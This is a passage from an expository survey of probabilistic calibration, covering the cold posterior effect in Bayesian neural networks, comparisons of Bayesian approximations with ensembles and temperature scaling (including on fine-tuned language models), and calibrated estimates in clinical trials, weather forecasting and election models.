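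Cooling is less useful for the very wide mean-field networks whose predictions return to the prior. For a simplified linear network, *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) proves that beyond some finite width, the best approximation gives every weight a mean of zero. Tempering multiplies the penalty for moving away from the prior by T. In Coker and colleagues' argument, the limit on how far the approximation can move then becomes 1/T times as large, but it still does not depend on the width. A fixed temperature can therefore only delay the return to the prior as width grows.

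#### Labels that are too good

For regression with normal noise, raising the likelihood to the power 1/T gives exactly the posterior of a model whose noise variance is T times as large. If an analyst assumes a noise variance of 4 when it is really 1, T = 0.25 corrects the error. A standard classifier has no such noise setting, but it can have a similar problem.

Suppose every label in a data set is known to be correct. One network gives the correct label a probability of 90 percent on each of ten images, and another gives it 99 percent. The likelihood favours the second network by only 1.1¹⁰, or 2.6 to 1, because ten correct labels are not surprising even at 90 percent. A posterior at T = 1 can therefore keep a lot of weight on networks that are less confident than the labels justify. At T = 0.1, the odds in favour of the second network rise to about 14,000 to 1.

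Laurence Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, argues that image datasets have unusually clean labels because of how people build them. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 had instructions to leave out doubtful images, and one of the dataset's creators then checked every label. In Aitchison's simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the dataset includes it only if they all agree. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 80 percent and "dog" 20 percent, three labellers all choose "cat" with probability 0.8³, or 51 percent, and "dog" with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. Otherwise, they leave the image out. An image accepted as a cat therefore contributes 0.8³ to the likelihood instead of 0.8, which is the same as tempering the likelihood with T = 1/3.

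In simulations of this process, T = 1 was best when the analysis used the correct likelihood and included the rejected images. When the analysis left out the selection, as is standard, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S. The relation was not exact because a cold posterior omits the information in the rejected images.

Aitchison then tested the theory on real data in three ways:

- **Selecting clear images.** He took 12,500 galaxies at random from a catalogue with about 50 volunteer labels for each, and another 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Cooling changed the test error and log score by a factor of about 3 for the clear galaxies, but by only about 20 percent for the random ones.
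- **Using more labels.** He trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using either one label per image or about 50. Cooling helped a great deal with one label and much less with 50.
- **Adding errors.** He replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the share of random labels rose, the benefit of cooling disappeared and then reversed.

The galaxy experiment is the most direct evidence, because it changes the selection while keeping the number of training images the same. The 50-label experiment is harder to interpret because fifty labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is almost the same as cooling. The benefit from cooling might therefore shrink even if it had another cause. Aitchison argues that the label-error experiment counts against a bad prior as the cause, since random labels should not affect how well the prior suits the weights. The result fits his theory,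 but also any other in which the standard likelihood implies more label noise than there is. He expects other causes to contribute too. He measured accuracy and log score but not ECE.

In 2022 Kapoor and colleagues used a likelihood with an adjustable level of label noise, and it matched or beat cold posteriors without any change of temperature. This supports the view that the standard likelihood overstates label noise, whether or not labellers' agreement is the reason.

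#### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues attributed most of the effect on CIFAR-10 to data augmentation. They ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler with and without augmentation, and with either batch normalisation or a substitute that treats each image separately.

| Training method | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
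| Augmentation, substitute | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| No augmentation, substitute | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Cooling helped both networks with data augmentation and harmed both without it, so batch normalisation does not explain the benefit. Wenzel and colleagues had already tried removing both augmentation and batch normalisation. They called the result slightly inconclusive but thought cooling still helped. Izmailov and colleagues took the same results to show that T = 1 was close to the best temperature.

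Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, reject the explanation that augmentation gives the network more data and so justifies a sharper posterior. Someone labels the original image once, and the altered copies inherit that label. Treating the copies as independent data would be valid only if a different person had labelled each one. There is also no obvious number of copies to use, since an image can be rotated by infinitely many angles.

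Another explanation is that ordinary augmentation does not use a valid likelihood. In effect, it averages the log-probability of the label over the altered copies of an image. Suppose the only labels are "cat" and "dog", and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another. Averaging the logs and exponentiating gives 0.67 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog". These add up to 0.89 instead of 1, and the total differs from image to image.

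Nabarro and colleagues constructed valid likelihoods by averaging either the probabilities or the logits over the copies before taking the logarithm. They computed the likelihood exactly for a fixed set of eight copies per image and used a close lower bound for unlimited random copies. The cold posterior effect remained in every version except one, which averaged logits over the fixed copies and performed worst of all. These changes should have removed the effect if the invalid likelihood were its cause. The best result came from averaging probabilities over random copies, at T = 0.001.

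They also found almost no effect without augmentation, but their conclusion is the opposite of Izmailov and colleagues'. Since augmentation improves predictions so much, they think a model with it is probably closer to the truth, and that little can be learned about the cause from the model without it. The table gives this view some support, since its best result comes from augmentation at T = 0.1. But good predictions after cooling do not show that a likelihood is right. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that augmentation softens the likelihood and so makes the network underconfident, which would connect the effect of augmentation to overstated label noise.

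#### The prior, or a posterior that fits too loosely

Wenzel and colleagues thought the prior was part of the problem. They gave every weight an independent normal prior with variance 1. A typical network drawn from this prior put most of the CIFAR-10 training images into the same few classes. This prior resembles the wide prior on log-odds described earlier, which favoured extreme probabilities. The cold posterior effect appeared at every prior variance they tried, and it was stronger in deeper and wider networks. The results suggest that the prior contributes to the effect, but they rule out simply changing its scale as a cure.

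A better prior does not always reduce the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues report that when Fortuin and colleagues gave neighbouring weights in image filters correlated priors, a ResNet performed better on CIFAR-10 but the effect grew. The size of the effect is therefore a poor measure of how bad a prior is.

Aitchison found the effect in single networks too, so averaging over the posterior cannot be its only source. Cooling the whole posterior would not move its peak, so he strengthened only the likelihood, which greatly improved a ResNet's accuracy and log score. This shows that the original balance between the prior and the data was wrong. It does not show whether the prior was too strong or the likelihood too weak, because a single network's weights depend only on their relative strength.

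Zhang and colleagues later proved that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to a cold posterior effect only if the posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data too loosely. This explains why lowering the temperature can remedy either fault. It also explains why Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, whose curves followed the noise too closely, needed a higher temperature instead.

The evidence suggests that the cold posterior effect has several causes rather than one. Noci and colleagues (2021) tested the main explanations separately and found that artificial curation, data augmentation and a bad prior could each produce the effect without the others. However, they did not find it in a real curated data set, and augmentation was not necessary for it. An analyst who finds that T = 0.01 works best therefore knows that something in the model or the computation is wrong, but cannot tell from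 this result what it is.

Lower temperatures also help in at least one setting without labelled images, so image labelling cannot be the reason there. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies agents that learn to play simple games by trial and error, using Bayesian neural networks to estimate the value of each action. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs of each game, agents with colder posteriors performed better. But these results concern success at the games, and an agent can choose good actions while being badly calibrated about their value.

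#### Which measure improves?

Most experiments on cold posteriors measured accuracy and log score, so they provide weaker evidence about ECE, which often does not improve at the same temperatures. Nabarro and colleagues explain one reason with two forecasts. One gives an event a probability of 0.001 percent when it happens 0.1 percent of the time, and the other gives 40 percent when the event happens 60 percent of the time. The gaps are about 0.1 and 20 percentage points, so the second error counts about 200 times as much in the ECE. Under the log score, it adds only about 22 times as much expected loss. A temperature that mainly corrects moderate probabilities can therefore improve the ECE while making the log score worse, if it also makes the predicted probabilities of rare events too low.

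Cooling has mixed effects on corrupted images. On MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, cooling to T = 0.001 raised HMC's accuracy to about that of a single network, because the random weights in unused directions became much smaller. When Izmailov and colleagues tried T = 0.01 on a wider range of corruptions, it helped with some kinds of noise but reduced accuracy under brightness changes and added stripes, with little improvement on average. On CIFAR-10, cooling raised accuracy on some corrupted images but significantly worsened performance on clean ones.

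## Benchmarks of practical approximations against ensembles and recalibrated networks

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo takes too much computation for most neural networks, so Bayesian versions usually rely on faster approximations. On test data that resemble the training data, the best of these are usually about as well calibrated as an ordinary network corrected with temperature scaling. They have a clearer advantage when there are too few labelled examples to fit the correction. Some published comparisons leave the ordinary networks or ensembles uncorrected, which makes the Bayesian methods look better.

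In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were accurate but typically overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected much of the overconfidence. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on data that they shifted progressively further from the training data. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling did well on the original data but lost its advantage under shift, while deep ensembles performed best overall.

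### How the methods work

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by a temperature T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If two classes have logits of 4 and 0, the network gives the first a probability of 98 percent. With T = 2, the logits become 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 88 percent. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) explain in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that analysts usually choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. The predicted labels stay the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The main drawback is that the held-out data could have been used for training.

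A deep ensemble can need recalibration even if its members don't. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and three calibrated networks each give "cat" a probability of 80 percent from independent evidence. The combined evidence justifies 98 percent, but the ensemble's average is still 80 percent. The gap is smaller in practice because networks trained on the same data are far from independent. One remedy is to fit a single temperature to the ensemble's combined predictions. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's tests on images, graphs, tables and text, tuning the ensemble as a whole generally matched or improved on tuning each member separately.

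The Laplace approximation uses the curvature matrix F of the loss at a network's trained weights. To save memory, a common version approximates the block of F for each layer as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. The covariance of the weights is then

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where λ is the prior precision, or one over the prior variance. Linearising the network around its trained weights gives a normal distribution for the logits, and the prediction averages the softmax over samples from it. In this version, λ changes the uncertainty but not the trained weights, so choosing λ on held-out data is a lot like choosing a temperature.

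Variational training learns a mean and a variance for each weight. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) is an optimiser that does this with little more compute than ordinary training, according to *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026). At each step, it computes the loss at randomly perturbed weights and updates a running estimate of the loss's curvature. It gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to this curvature, so the weights that affect the loss most vary least. However, *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds in a network with 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

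Monte Carlo dropout is the simplest of the Bayesian methods because it needs only ordinary training with dropout and several random forward passes for each prediction.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

*Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park et al., 2026) calls deep ensembles a non-Bayesian alternative. Training moves each member towards a low loss instead of sampling weights in proportion to their posterior probability. In ridge regression, for example, every random start leads to the same coefficients, so an ensemble would show no uncertainty about them even with little data, when the posterior would be wide. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht et al., 2026) adds that an ensemble's diversity depends on settings such as the batch size and learning rate, which people usually choose without considering diversity.

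Heiss and colleagues also describe an ensemble as an approximation to the posterior predictive. Networks trained from different starts tend to end up near different peaks of the posterior, which a single normal distribution cannot cover. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, ensembles came closer to the near-exact posterior predictive than the mean-field approximation did. An ensemble is therefore a reasonable approximation to Bayesian prediction for some large networks, but it isn't Bayesian inference in general. Whether "Bayesian methods" beat the alternatives can depend on whether ensembles are counted as Bayesian.

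### Low-rank variational networks against ensembles

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduce the computing resources needed for variational training by writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, W = ABᵀ. The entries of A and B are independent under the approximation, but entries of W that share factors can be correlated. Toure and Stephens trained networks to predict deaths among 44,896 intensive-care patients and to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

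| Method | Log loss, intensive care | Log loss, film reviews | Parameters, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.284 | 0.490 | 9.9 million |
| Ensemble of five | 0.300 | 0.434 | 49.6 million |
| Mean-field variational | 0.401 | 0.552 | 19.8 million |
| Low-rank variational | 0.433 | 0.527 | 1.5 million |

Both variational networks had a worse log loss than the single network on both tasks. In the intensive-care task, 8.4 percent of patients died, and predicting that risk for every patient would give a log loss of about 0.29, better than every method in the table except the single network. All four methods still ranked patients well, giving a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about 90 percent of the time or more. Recalibration can often correct probabilities that are wrong but well ranked, though Toure and Stephens's main comparison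 does not include a recalibrated network.

The low-rank network was better than the ensemble at recognising unfamiliar patients. Toure and Stephens used the disagreement between sampled networks to distinguish newborns from the adults in the training data. Disagreement was higher for a newborn than for an adult 80 percent of the time with the low-rank network, compared with 74 percent with the ensemble.

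In a third test, forecasting air pollution in Beijing, the low-rank network's intervals contained 79 percent of the outcomes and the ensemble's only 31 percent. This gap may overstate the Bayesian advantage, because the ensemble may have been a weak one. Toure and Stephens give no coverage for the single network, which suggests that each network predicted a pollution level without a margin of error. The ensemble's intervals would then reflect only the disagreement among its five members, not the noise in the outcomes. Deep ensembles for regression normally avoid this by having each network predict a variance as well.

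### Two numbers instead of one temperature

A single temperature makes all of an ensemble's predictions more or less confident together. Heiss and colleagues' method, JUCAL, uses two numbers, so that it can adjust the disagreement between members separately. If f_m is the logits of member m and f̄ is their average over the members, the new logits are

[f̄ + c₂(f_m − f̄)] / c₁.

The number c₁ is an ordinary temperature for each member, and c₂ scales the disagreement among members. The method fits both by minimising the log loss of the averaged probabilities on held-out data.

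Suppose an ensemble has two members. On a familiar image, both give "cat" log-odds of 2, so the average probability is 88 percent. On an unfamiliar image, they give log-odds of 0 and 4, and the average probability is 74 percent. Setting c₂ = 2 changes the unfamiliar pair to −2 and 6, which lowers the average to 56 percent and leaves the familiar image at 88 percent. A single temperature, applied after averaging, that lowered the unfamiliar image to 56 percent would also lower the familiar one to 61 percent.

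Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters, using six text-classification datasets, each at full size and at a tenth of that size. The baselines included temperature-scaled ensembles. JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15 percent, and on most datasets an ensemble of five models with JUCAL beat a temperature-scaled ensemble of 50. The method needs a good supply of labelled data, and Heiss and colleagues say their calibration sets were rather large.

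### Fine-tuned language models

Large language models have too many weights for most Bayesian methods, so researchers usually apply these methods to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA learns about 65,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Bayesian versions put a distribution over some or all of the correction.

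*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. BLoB learns a mean and a variance for every entry of A. ScalaBL, which some of the same researchers developed, learns only eight variances for a rank-8 correction. The table shows results on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Method | ECE, 0.6 billion parameters | Log loss, 0.6 billion | ECE, 1.7 billion parameters | Log loss, 1.7 billion |
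|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.363 | 3.96 | 0.200 | 1.97 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.084 | 1.06 | 0.064 | 0.66 |
| Dropout | 0.348 | 3.88 | 0.200 | 1.96 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.245 | 2.53 | 0.147 | 1.42 |
| Laplace | 0.057 | 1.03 | 0.183 | 0.74 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.63 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 1.02 | 0.072 | 0.60 |

Giving each answer a probability of 25 percent gives a log loss of 1.39. Even the larger model did worse than this after ordinary fine-tuning, although it was right 78 percent of the time, because it was so confident when it was wrong. Temperature scaling removed most of this error. BLoB did better than temperature scaling with the smaller model and about as well with the larger one. The ensemble did badly, but Samplawski and colleagues did not recalibrate it, so the table does not show whether BLoB would beat a temperature-scaled ensemble.

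Temperature scaling also had more data, since it used 299 labelled questions in addition to the 1,119 training questions. The imbalance was much larger on Winogrande, a test of common sense in which the model fills in a blank. Samplawski and colleagues used training sets of 160 to 10,234 sentences and a validation set of 30,164. In practice, someone with 30,164 labelled sentences would train on most of them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, and the differences among all the methods shrank as it grew.

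Samplawski and colleagues conclude that when the main goal is a calibrated classifier, collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling is probably easier than using a Bayesian method. The sampling methods they tested, including dropout, need ten passes through the network for each prediction, and most need extra work during or after training. They found a stronger case for Bayesian methods when the model was used to choose which examples people should label next. In that test, which involved matching equations to graphs, every Bayesian method except Laplace improved the log loss.

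#### When held-out data are scarce

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, made a fairer comparison by setting aside 20 percent of the labelled examples and training every method on the rest. They used RoBERTa-large, an older language model, and applied a temperature to the Bayesian predictions as well as the ordinary ones. Their method estimates the prior precision before fine-tuning, from correlations between the pretrained model's errors on different examples. These are the log losses on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories:

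| Method | 64 examples | 1,024 examples | 4,096 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Laplace, their prior | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Laplace, their prior, with temperature scaling | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Laplace, prior chosen by marginal likelihood | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.35 |

Laplace with their prior was much better than ordinary fine-tuning and needed no held-out data. After temperature scaling of both, however, Laplace had no advantage in log loss, and its ECE was higher (0.018 against 0.008 with 4,096 examples). Maximising the marginal likelihood, the usual Bayesian way to choose this prior, did serious harm, reducing accuracy from 86 to 40 percent with 64 examples.

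On a set of film reviews with only 64 examples, 13 of them held out, temperature scaling raised the log loss of ordinary fine-tuning from 0.94 to 1.30. Laplace without a temperature had a log loss of 0.48, and the pretrained model with no fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.46. A likely reason for the failure of temperature scaling is that a network with 88 percent accuracy has about a 20 percent chance of getting all 13 held-out reviews right. If it does, the log loss on those reviews keeps falling as the temperature falls, so the lowest temperature tried, in this case 0.1, looks best. The network then becomes extremely confident, and its mistakes on the test set greatly increase the log loss. Adding a temperature to the Laplace predictions did similar damage.

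*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a larger Bayesian advantage. Its more structured variational method was more accurate and better calibrated than temperature scaling or Laplace on the small version of Winogrande, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This is evidence that recalibration does not always match a Bayesian method, but it comes from the method's developers.

#### Questions unlike the training data

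Neither approximate Bayesian methods nor temperature scaling is reliable when the test questions differ a lot from those used for training or calibration. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for C-LoRA, an earlier Bayesian method, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on elementary science questions. The model's ECE was 0.07 on similar questions, but 0.26 on chemistry and 0.30 on physics, where its accuracy also fell below 50 percent. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling had the best ECE for most models when the test questions matched the calibration data. On questions from a different source, it raised a Llama model's ECE from 0.18 to 0.25. This can happen when a temperature fitted to easy questions is too low for hard ones.

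Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical scans and measured how confident models were on the questions they got wrong. Laplace and the variational methods were much less confident than ordinary fine-tuning, but temperature scaling was again competitive.

### Networks that imitate Bayesian prediction

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is trained to do Bayesian prediction directly, without a posterior over its weights. Researchers write a program that generates random tables of data, and train the network to predict a missing label from the other rows of each table. Given a real table, the trained network predicts the missing labels in a single pass, without further training.

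The program that generates the tables is the prior. Since the posterior predictive has the best expected log score on data drawn from the prior, training on enough of these tables pushes the network towards it. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate three reasons why a PFN can still predict worse than someone who knew the process behind a real table:

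- The table is finite, so even exact Bayesian prediction is uncertain about that process.
- Real tables may differ from the synthetic ones, which makes the prior wrong.
- The network may not match the posterior predictive of its own prior. This is the amortisation error.

To measure the amortisation error, Hülskamp and colleagues generated labels with small random neural networks, for which they could approximate the posterior predictive by running 24 Markov chains on each table. The chains predicted slightly better than the PFN, and the gap was largest for table sizes that had been rare in training.

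For realistic synthetic priors, nobody can compute the exact probabilities, so researchers trained several PFNs independently and measured how much their predictions differed. Averaging can remove only the errors that the networks do not share. If the exact probability is 70 percent, averaging predictions of 60 and 80 percent removes the whole error, but averaging 75 and 85 percent leaves an error of 10 points. In one small model, two PFNs chose different labels for 9.1 percent of cases after moderate training. Training on much more synthetic data reduced this only to 7.6 percent.

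On 30 real datasets with up to 1,000 rows of context, ensembles improved the log score by 1.7 to 3.1 percent over their average member. Averaging over an IVON posterior improved it by 0.2 to 2.5 percent over the posterior mean. These gains were smallest in larger models, and there was no improvement with 10,000 rows. Running a sampler from each ensemble member added at most 0.4 percent to the ensemble's gain, probably because IVON and the sampler explore the weights around one solution, while the ensemble combines different solutions. Hülskamp and colleagues measured accuracy, ranking and log score but not ECE, so these gains are not evidence about calibration alone. The gains on real data also mix the amortisation error with the effects of a wrong prior.

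### What the scores can hide

Most of the language-model comparisons use the ECE, but Samplawski and colleagues computed it with 15 bins and Kuśmierczyk and colleagues with ten. Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero, because its accuracy within each bin varies by chance. Its expected ECE is about 0.05 if 500 test questions are spread evenly over ten bins, with confidences from 30 to 97 percent. OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, has 500 test questions. With the smallest Qwen3 model, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.056 on it, BLoB 0.052 and ScalaBL 0.046. These differences are too small to show which method is best calibrated.

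A much worse network can also have a better ECE. With 64 examples of AG News, the Laplace approximation with the badly chosen prior had an ECE of 0.106, slightly better than the 0.119 of ordinary fine-tuning, although it was right less than half as often and had a worse log loss. In *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), temperature scaling improved a model's log loss on satellite images from 0.332 to 0.327 but worsened its ECE from 0.017 to 0.022.

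Benchmarks also tend to overstate the performance of methods tuned on data that resemble the test set. This applies to Bayesian methods as well as temperature scaling. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026), for example, uses validation data to tune IVON and then to fit a scaling factor for each layer. Good results from this procedure are weak evidence of how well it would work on unfamiliar data.

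Switching to a Bayesian method usually changes several things at once. BLoB raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 60 to 63 percent, so it changed what the model learned as well as its confidence. For IVON, the results in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) separate the effect of training from the effect of averaging over the posterior. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the ECE was 0.026 with AdamW, a standard optimiser, 0.018 with the mean of IVON's weights, and 0.013 when averaging over samples. More than half the improvement therefore came from training with IVON, before any averaging. Dropout also reached 0.013. In *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026), averaging over eight samples instead of using IVON's mean weights reduced the ECE on one group of questions from 0.186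 to 0.156 with no change in accuracy.

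## Estimates and forecasts checked against real outcomes

Records from medicine, weather forecasting and elections come from models with the kinds of errors found in practice, and people rely on the results. These records are harder to interpret than simulations because nobody can rerun an election and forecasters often change their models between outcomes.

### Clinical trials and the flat prior

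The standard 95 percent interval for a treatment effect is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is also a credible interval under a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible, however large. Across a large collection of trials, the flat prior is an assumption about how big effects usually are. Researchers can test that assumption, even though the prior looks like a harmless convention in a single trial.

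Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, took the main result of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database. Each trial has an estimate b and a standard error s. The true effect β is unknown, but

b/s = β/s + noise,

where the noise is approximately normal with variance 1. Because the distribution of the noise is known, the spread of b/s (the z-score) reveals the spread of β/s (the signal-to-noise ratio). Van Zwet and colleagues fitted the z-scores with a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero, then subtracted 1 from the variance of each.

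Under a flat prior, a signal-to-noise ratio near 20 would be as common as one near 1. In the estimated distribution, half of the trials have an absolute ratio below 0.84, and 90 percent have one below 3.01. The median trial had only a 13 percent chance of a statistically significant result, although researchers usually plan for 80 or 90 percent. Van Zwet and colleagues attribute this mainly to treatments working less well than people hoped.

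Standard intervals still cover the true effect 95 percent of the time across all the trials. But readers pay most attention to significant results, and the fitted mixture implies lower coverage for those:

| Trials | Coverage of the standard 95% interval |
|---|---|
| All | 95% |
| Not significant | 97.5% |
| Significant (z-score beyond ±1.96) | 89% |
| z-score of exactly 1.96 | 93% |
| z-score of exactly 3 | 87% |

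A result that is only just significant also typically overstates the true effect by a factor of about 1.7.

The remedy is to use the estimated distribution as the prior. Suppose a treatment improves a symptom score by 19.6 points with a standard error of 10, giving a standard 95 percent interval of 0 to 39.2. With this prior, the posterior mean is 12.4 points, and the 95 percent credible interval runs from −3.5 to 31.3, which is shorter than the standard interval. If the prior is right, intervals computed this way contain the true effect in 95 percent of trials with the same z-score of 1.96.

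The chance that a second trial of the same size will give another significant result in the same direction also depends on the prior, and is 50 percent under the flat prior and 29 percent under the estimated prior. *How large should the next study be?* applies the same approach to planning replications, using a larger set of 45,955 z-scores from the Cochrane database.

The coverage figures are estimates, because nobody observed the true effects. They rest on the assumption that the trials' estimates are unbiased, which selective publication could make false. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reanalysed 23,551 of the z-scores with a method that guards against selective publication. The method discards most of the z-scores, leaving 6,119. The results are consistent with some, but limited, publication bias. This protection typically makes the intervals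 much wider.

How much to shrink an estimate also depends on which past trials are comparable. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) estimated a prior from 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage tests of a treatment. At a z-score of 1.96, the phase 3 prior divides the estimate by 1.15, while the prior from all trials divides it by about 1.6. The chance that the true effect has the opposite sign to the estimate is about 3 percent under the phase 3 prior and 7 percent under the all-trials prior. Using the all-trials prior for a phase 3 trial would therefore shrink a promising result too much. Van Zwet and colleagues accept that both Bayesians and frequentists may object to treating a new trial as one more draw from the database, and they offer their method as a supplement to other analyses.

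### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasters learn the truth within days and can check thousands of forecasts. They often run a physical model of the atmosphere several times from different starting conditions, which gives an ensemble of forecasts. (Unlike a deep ensemble, it contains no neural networks.)

Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, studied a five-member ensemble for the Pacific Northwest. If the actual temperature were one more draw from the same distribution as the five forecasts, it would be equally likely to take any of six ranks among them. Four of those ranks lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, so the temperature would fall in that range 66.7 percent of the time. For forecasts two days ahead between January and June 2000, it fell there only 28.7 percent of the time. The five runs had different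 starting conditions, which capture only part of the uncertainty, and they all shared the faults of one physical model.

Raftery and colleagues replaced each forecast f_k with a normal distribution and averaged the five:

p(y) = Σ w_k × Normal(y; a_k + b_k f_k, σ²).

The numbers a_k and b_k correct the bias of member k. The weight w_k is the probability that member k gives the best forecast, and σ² describes how far even the best forecast tends to miss. The variance of the combined forecast is the variance between the corrected forecasts plus σ², which the raw ensemble leaves out. The method estimates all these numbers from the previous 25 days.

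| Interval | Coverage, temperature | Average width, temperature | Coverage, pressure | Average width, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the raw ensemble (should be 66.7%) | 28.7% | 2.5°C | 53.9% | 3.9 mb |
| Model averaging, 66.7% | 66.9% | 5.3°C | 65.4% | 4.9 mb |
| Model averaging, 90% | 90.0% | 9.6°C | 90.4% | 8.3 mb |
| Past weather only, 90% | 90.0% | 28.3°C | 90.0% | 21.8 mb |

The averaged forecasts are well calibrated and much sharper than forecasts from past weather alone. On one June day in Packwood, Washington, two ensemble members predicted about 11°C and three predicted 17 to 19°C. The actual temperature was 19.5°C, which was outside the ensemble's range but inside the 90 percent interval from model averaging.

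The exact 90.0 percent coverage for temperature slightly overstates the method's performance. Raftery and colleagues compared several training periods on the same data used for the final results, and coverage reached 90 percent at 25 days. The choice of training period can't explain most of the improvement over the raw ensemble, which is far larger than the differences between training periods.

The method is also less Bayesian than its name suggests, because it estimates the weights and σ mainly by maximum likelihood and then treats them as known. Its likelihood allows a different member to be best on each occasion, so the weights can stay spread out, unlike the posterior probabilities in the coin and evolutionary-tree examples.

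In 2005 Gneiting and colleagues, including Raftery, also proposed a regression-based rival, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). It predicts a single normal distribution with

mean = a + b₁f₁ + … + b_K f_K

variance = c + dS²,

where S² is the variance of the ensemble. Raftery (2009), in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting via Bayesian Model Averaging and EMOS*, presented both methods. Model averaging can produce a forecast with two peaks, as it did for Packwood, but most of its forecasts in the 2005 study had only one. EMOS is more flexible about variance. Model averaging always adds the full variance between the corrected forecasts, while EMOS can learn that disagreement means little and set d close to zero. This could help when an ensemble is too spread out. In a simulation of that case, Raftery and colleagues' 66.7 percent intervals covered 72 percent of outcomes. Both methods learn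 from recent errors, and that probably matters more for calibration than whether the method is called Bayesian.

Weather services have tried both approaches. Wilson, Beauregard and colleagues applied model averaging to Canada's ensemble in *Calibrated Surface Temperature Forecasts from the Canadian Ensemble Prediction System*. The UK Met Office's IMPROVER system includes EMOS.

Model averaging in this form makes a separate forecast for each place, so it can give each of ten towns a calibrated 20 percent chance of frost without giving the chance that all ten freeze on the same night. In an election forecast, that kind of joint probability largely determines who is likely to win.

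### Elections and shared polling errors

For the 2020 presidential election, Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, built a Bayesian model for The Economist. Its prior for election day came from past results, economic conditions and presidential approval, and it updated this prior with state and national polls. In the published version, *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the US Presidential Election* (2020), the expected support θ for Biden in a state poll follows

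logit(θ) = μ + α + ζ + ξ.

Here μ is opinion in the state that day, α is the effect of the pollster and the type of poll, ζ is an error in that poll alone, and ξ is an error shared by all the polls in the state. Averaging more polls reduces the effect of ζ but not of ξ. The model also lets ξ be correlated between states, because whatever makes polls wrong in Michigan probably makes them wrong in Wisconsin too.

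There have been too few elections to measure the correlations between states well. Heidemanns and colleagues started from similarities between states in past votes and in characteristics such as education, replaced negative correlations with zero, and then raised them all by a constant. They adjusted the details until the state and national swings looked reasonable.

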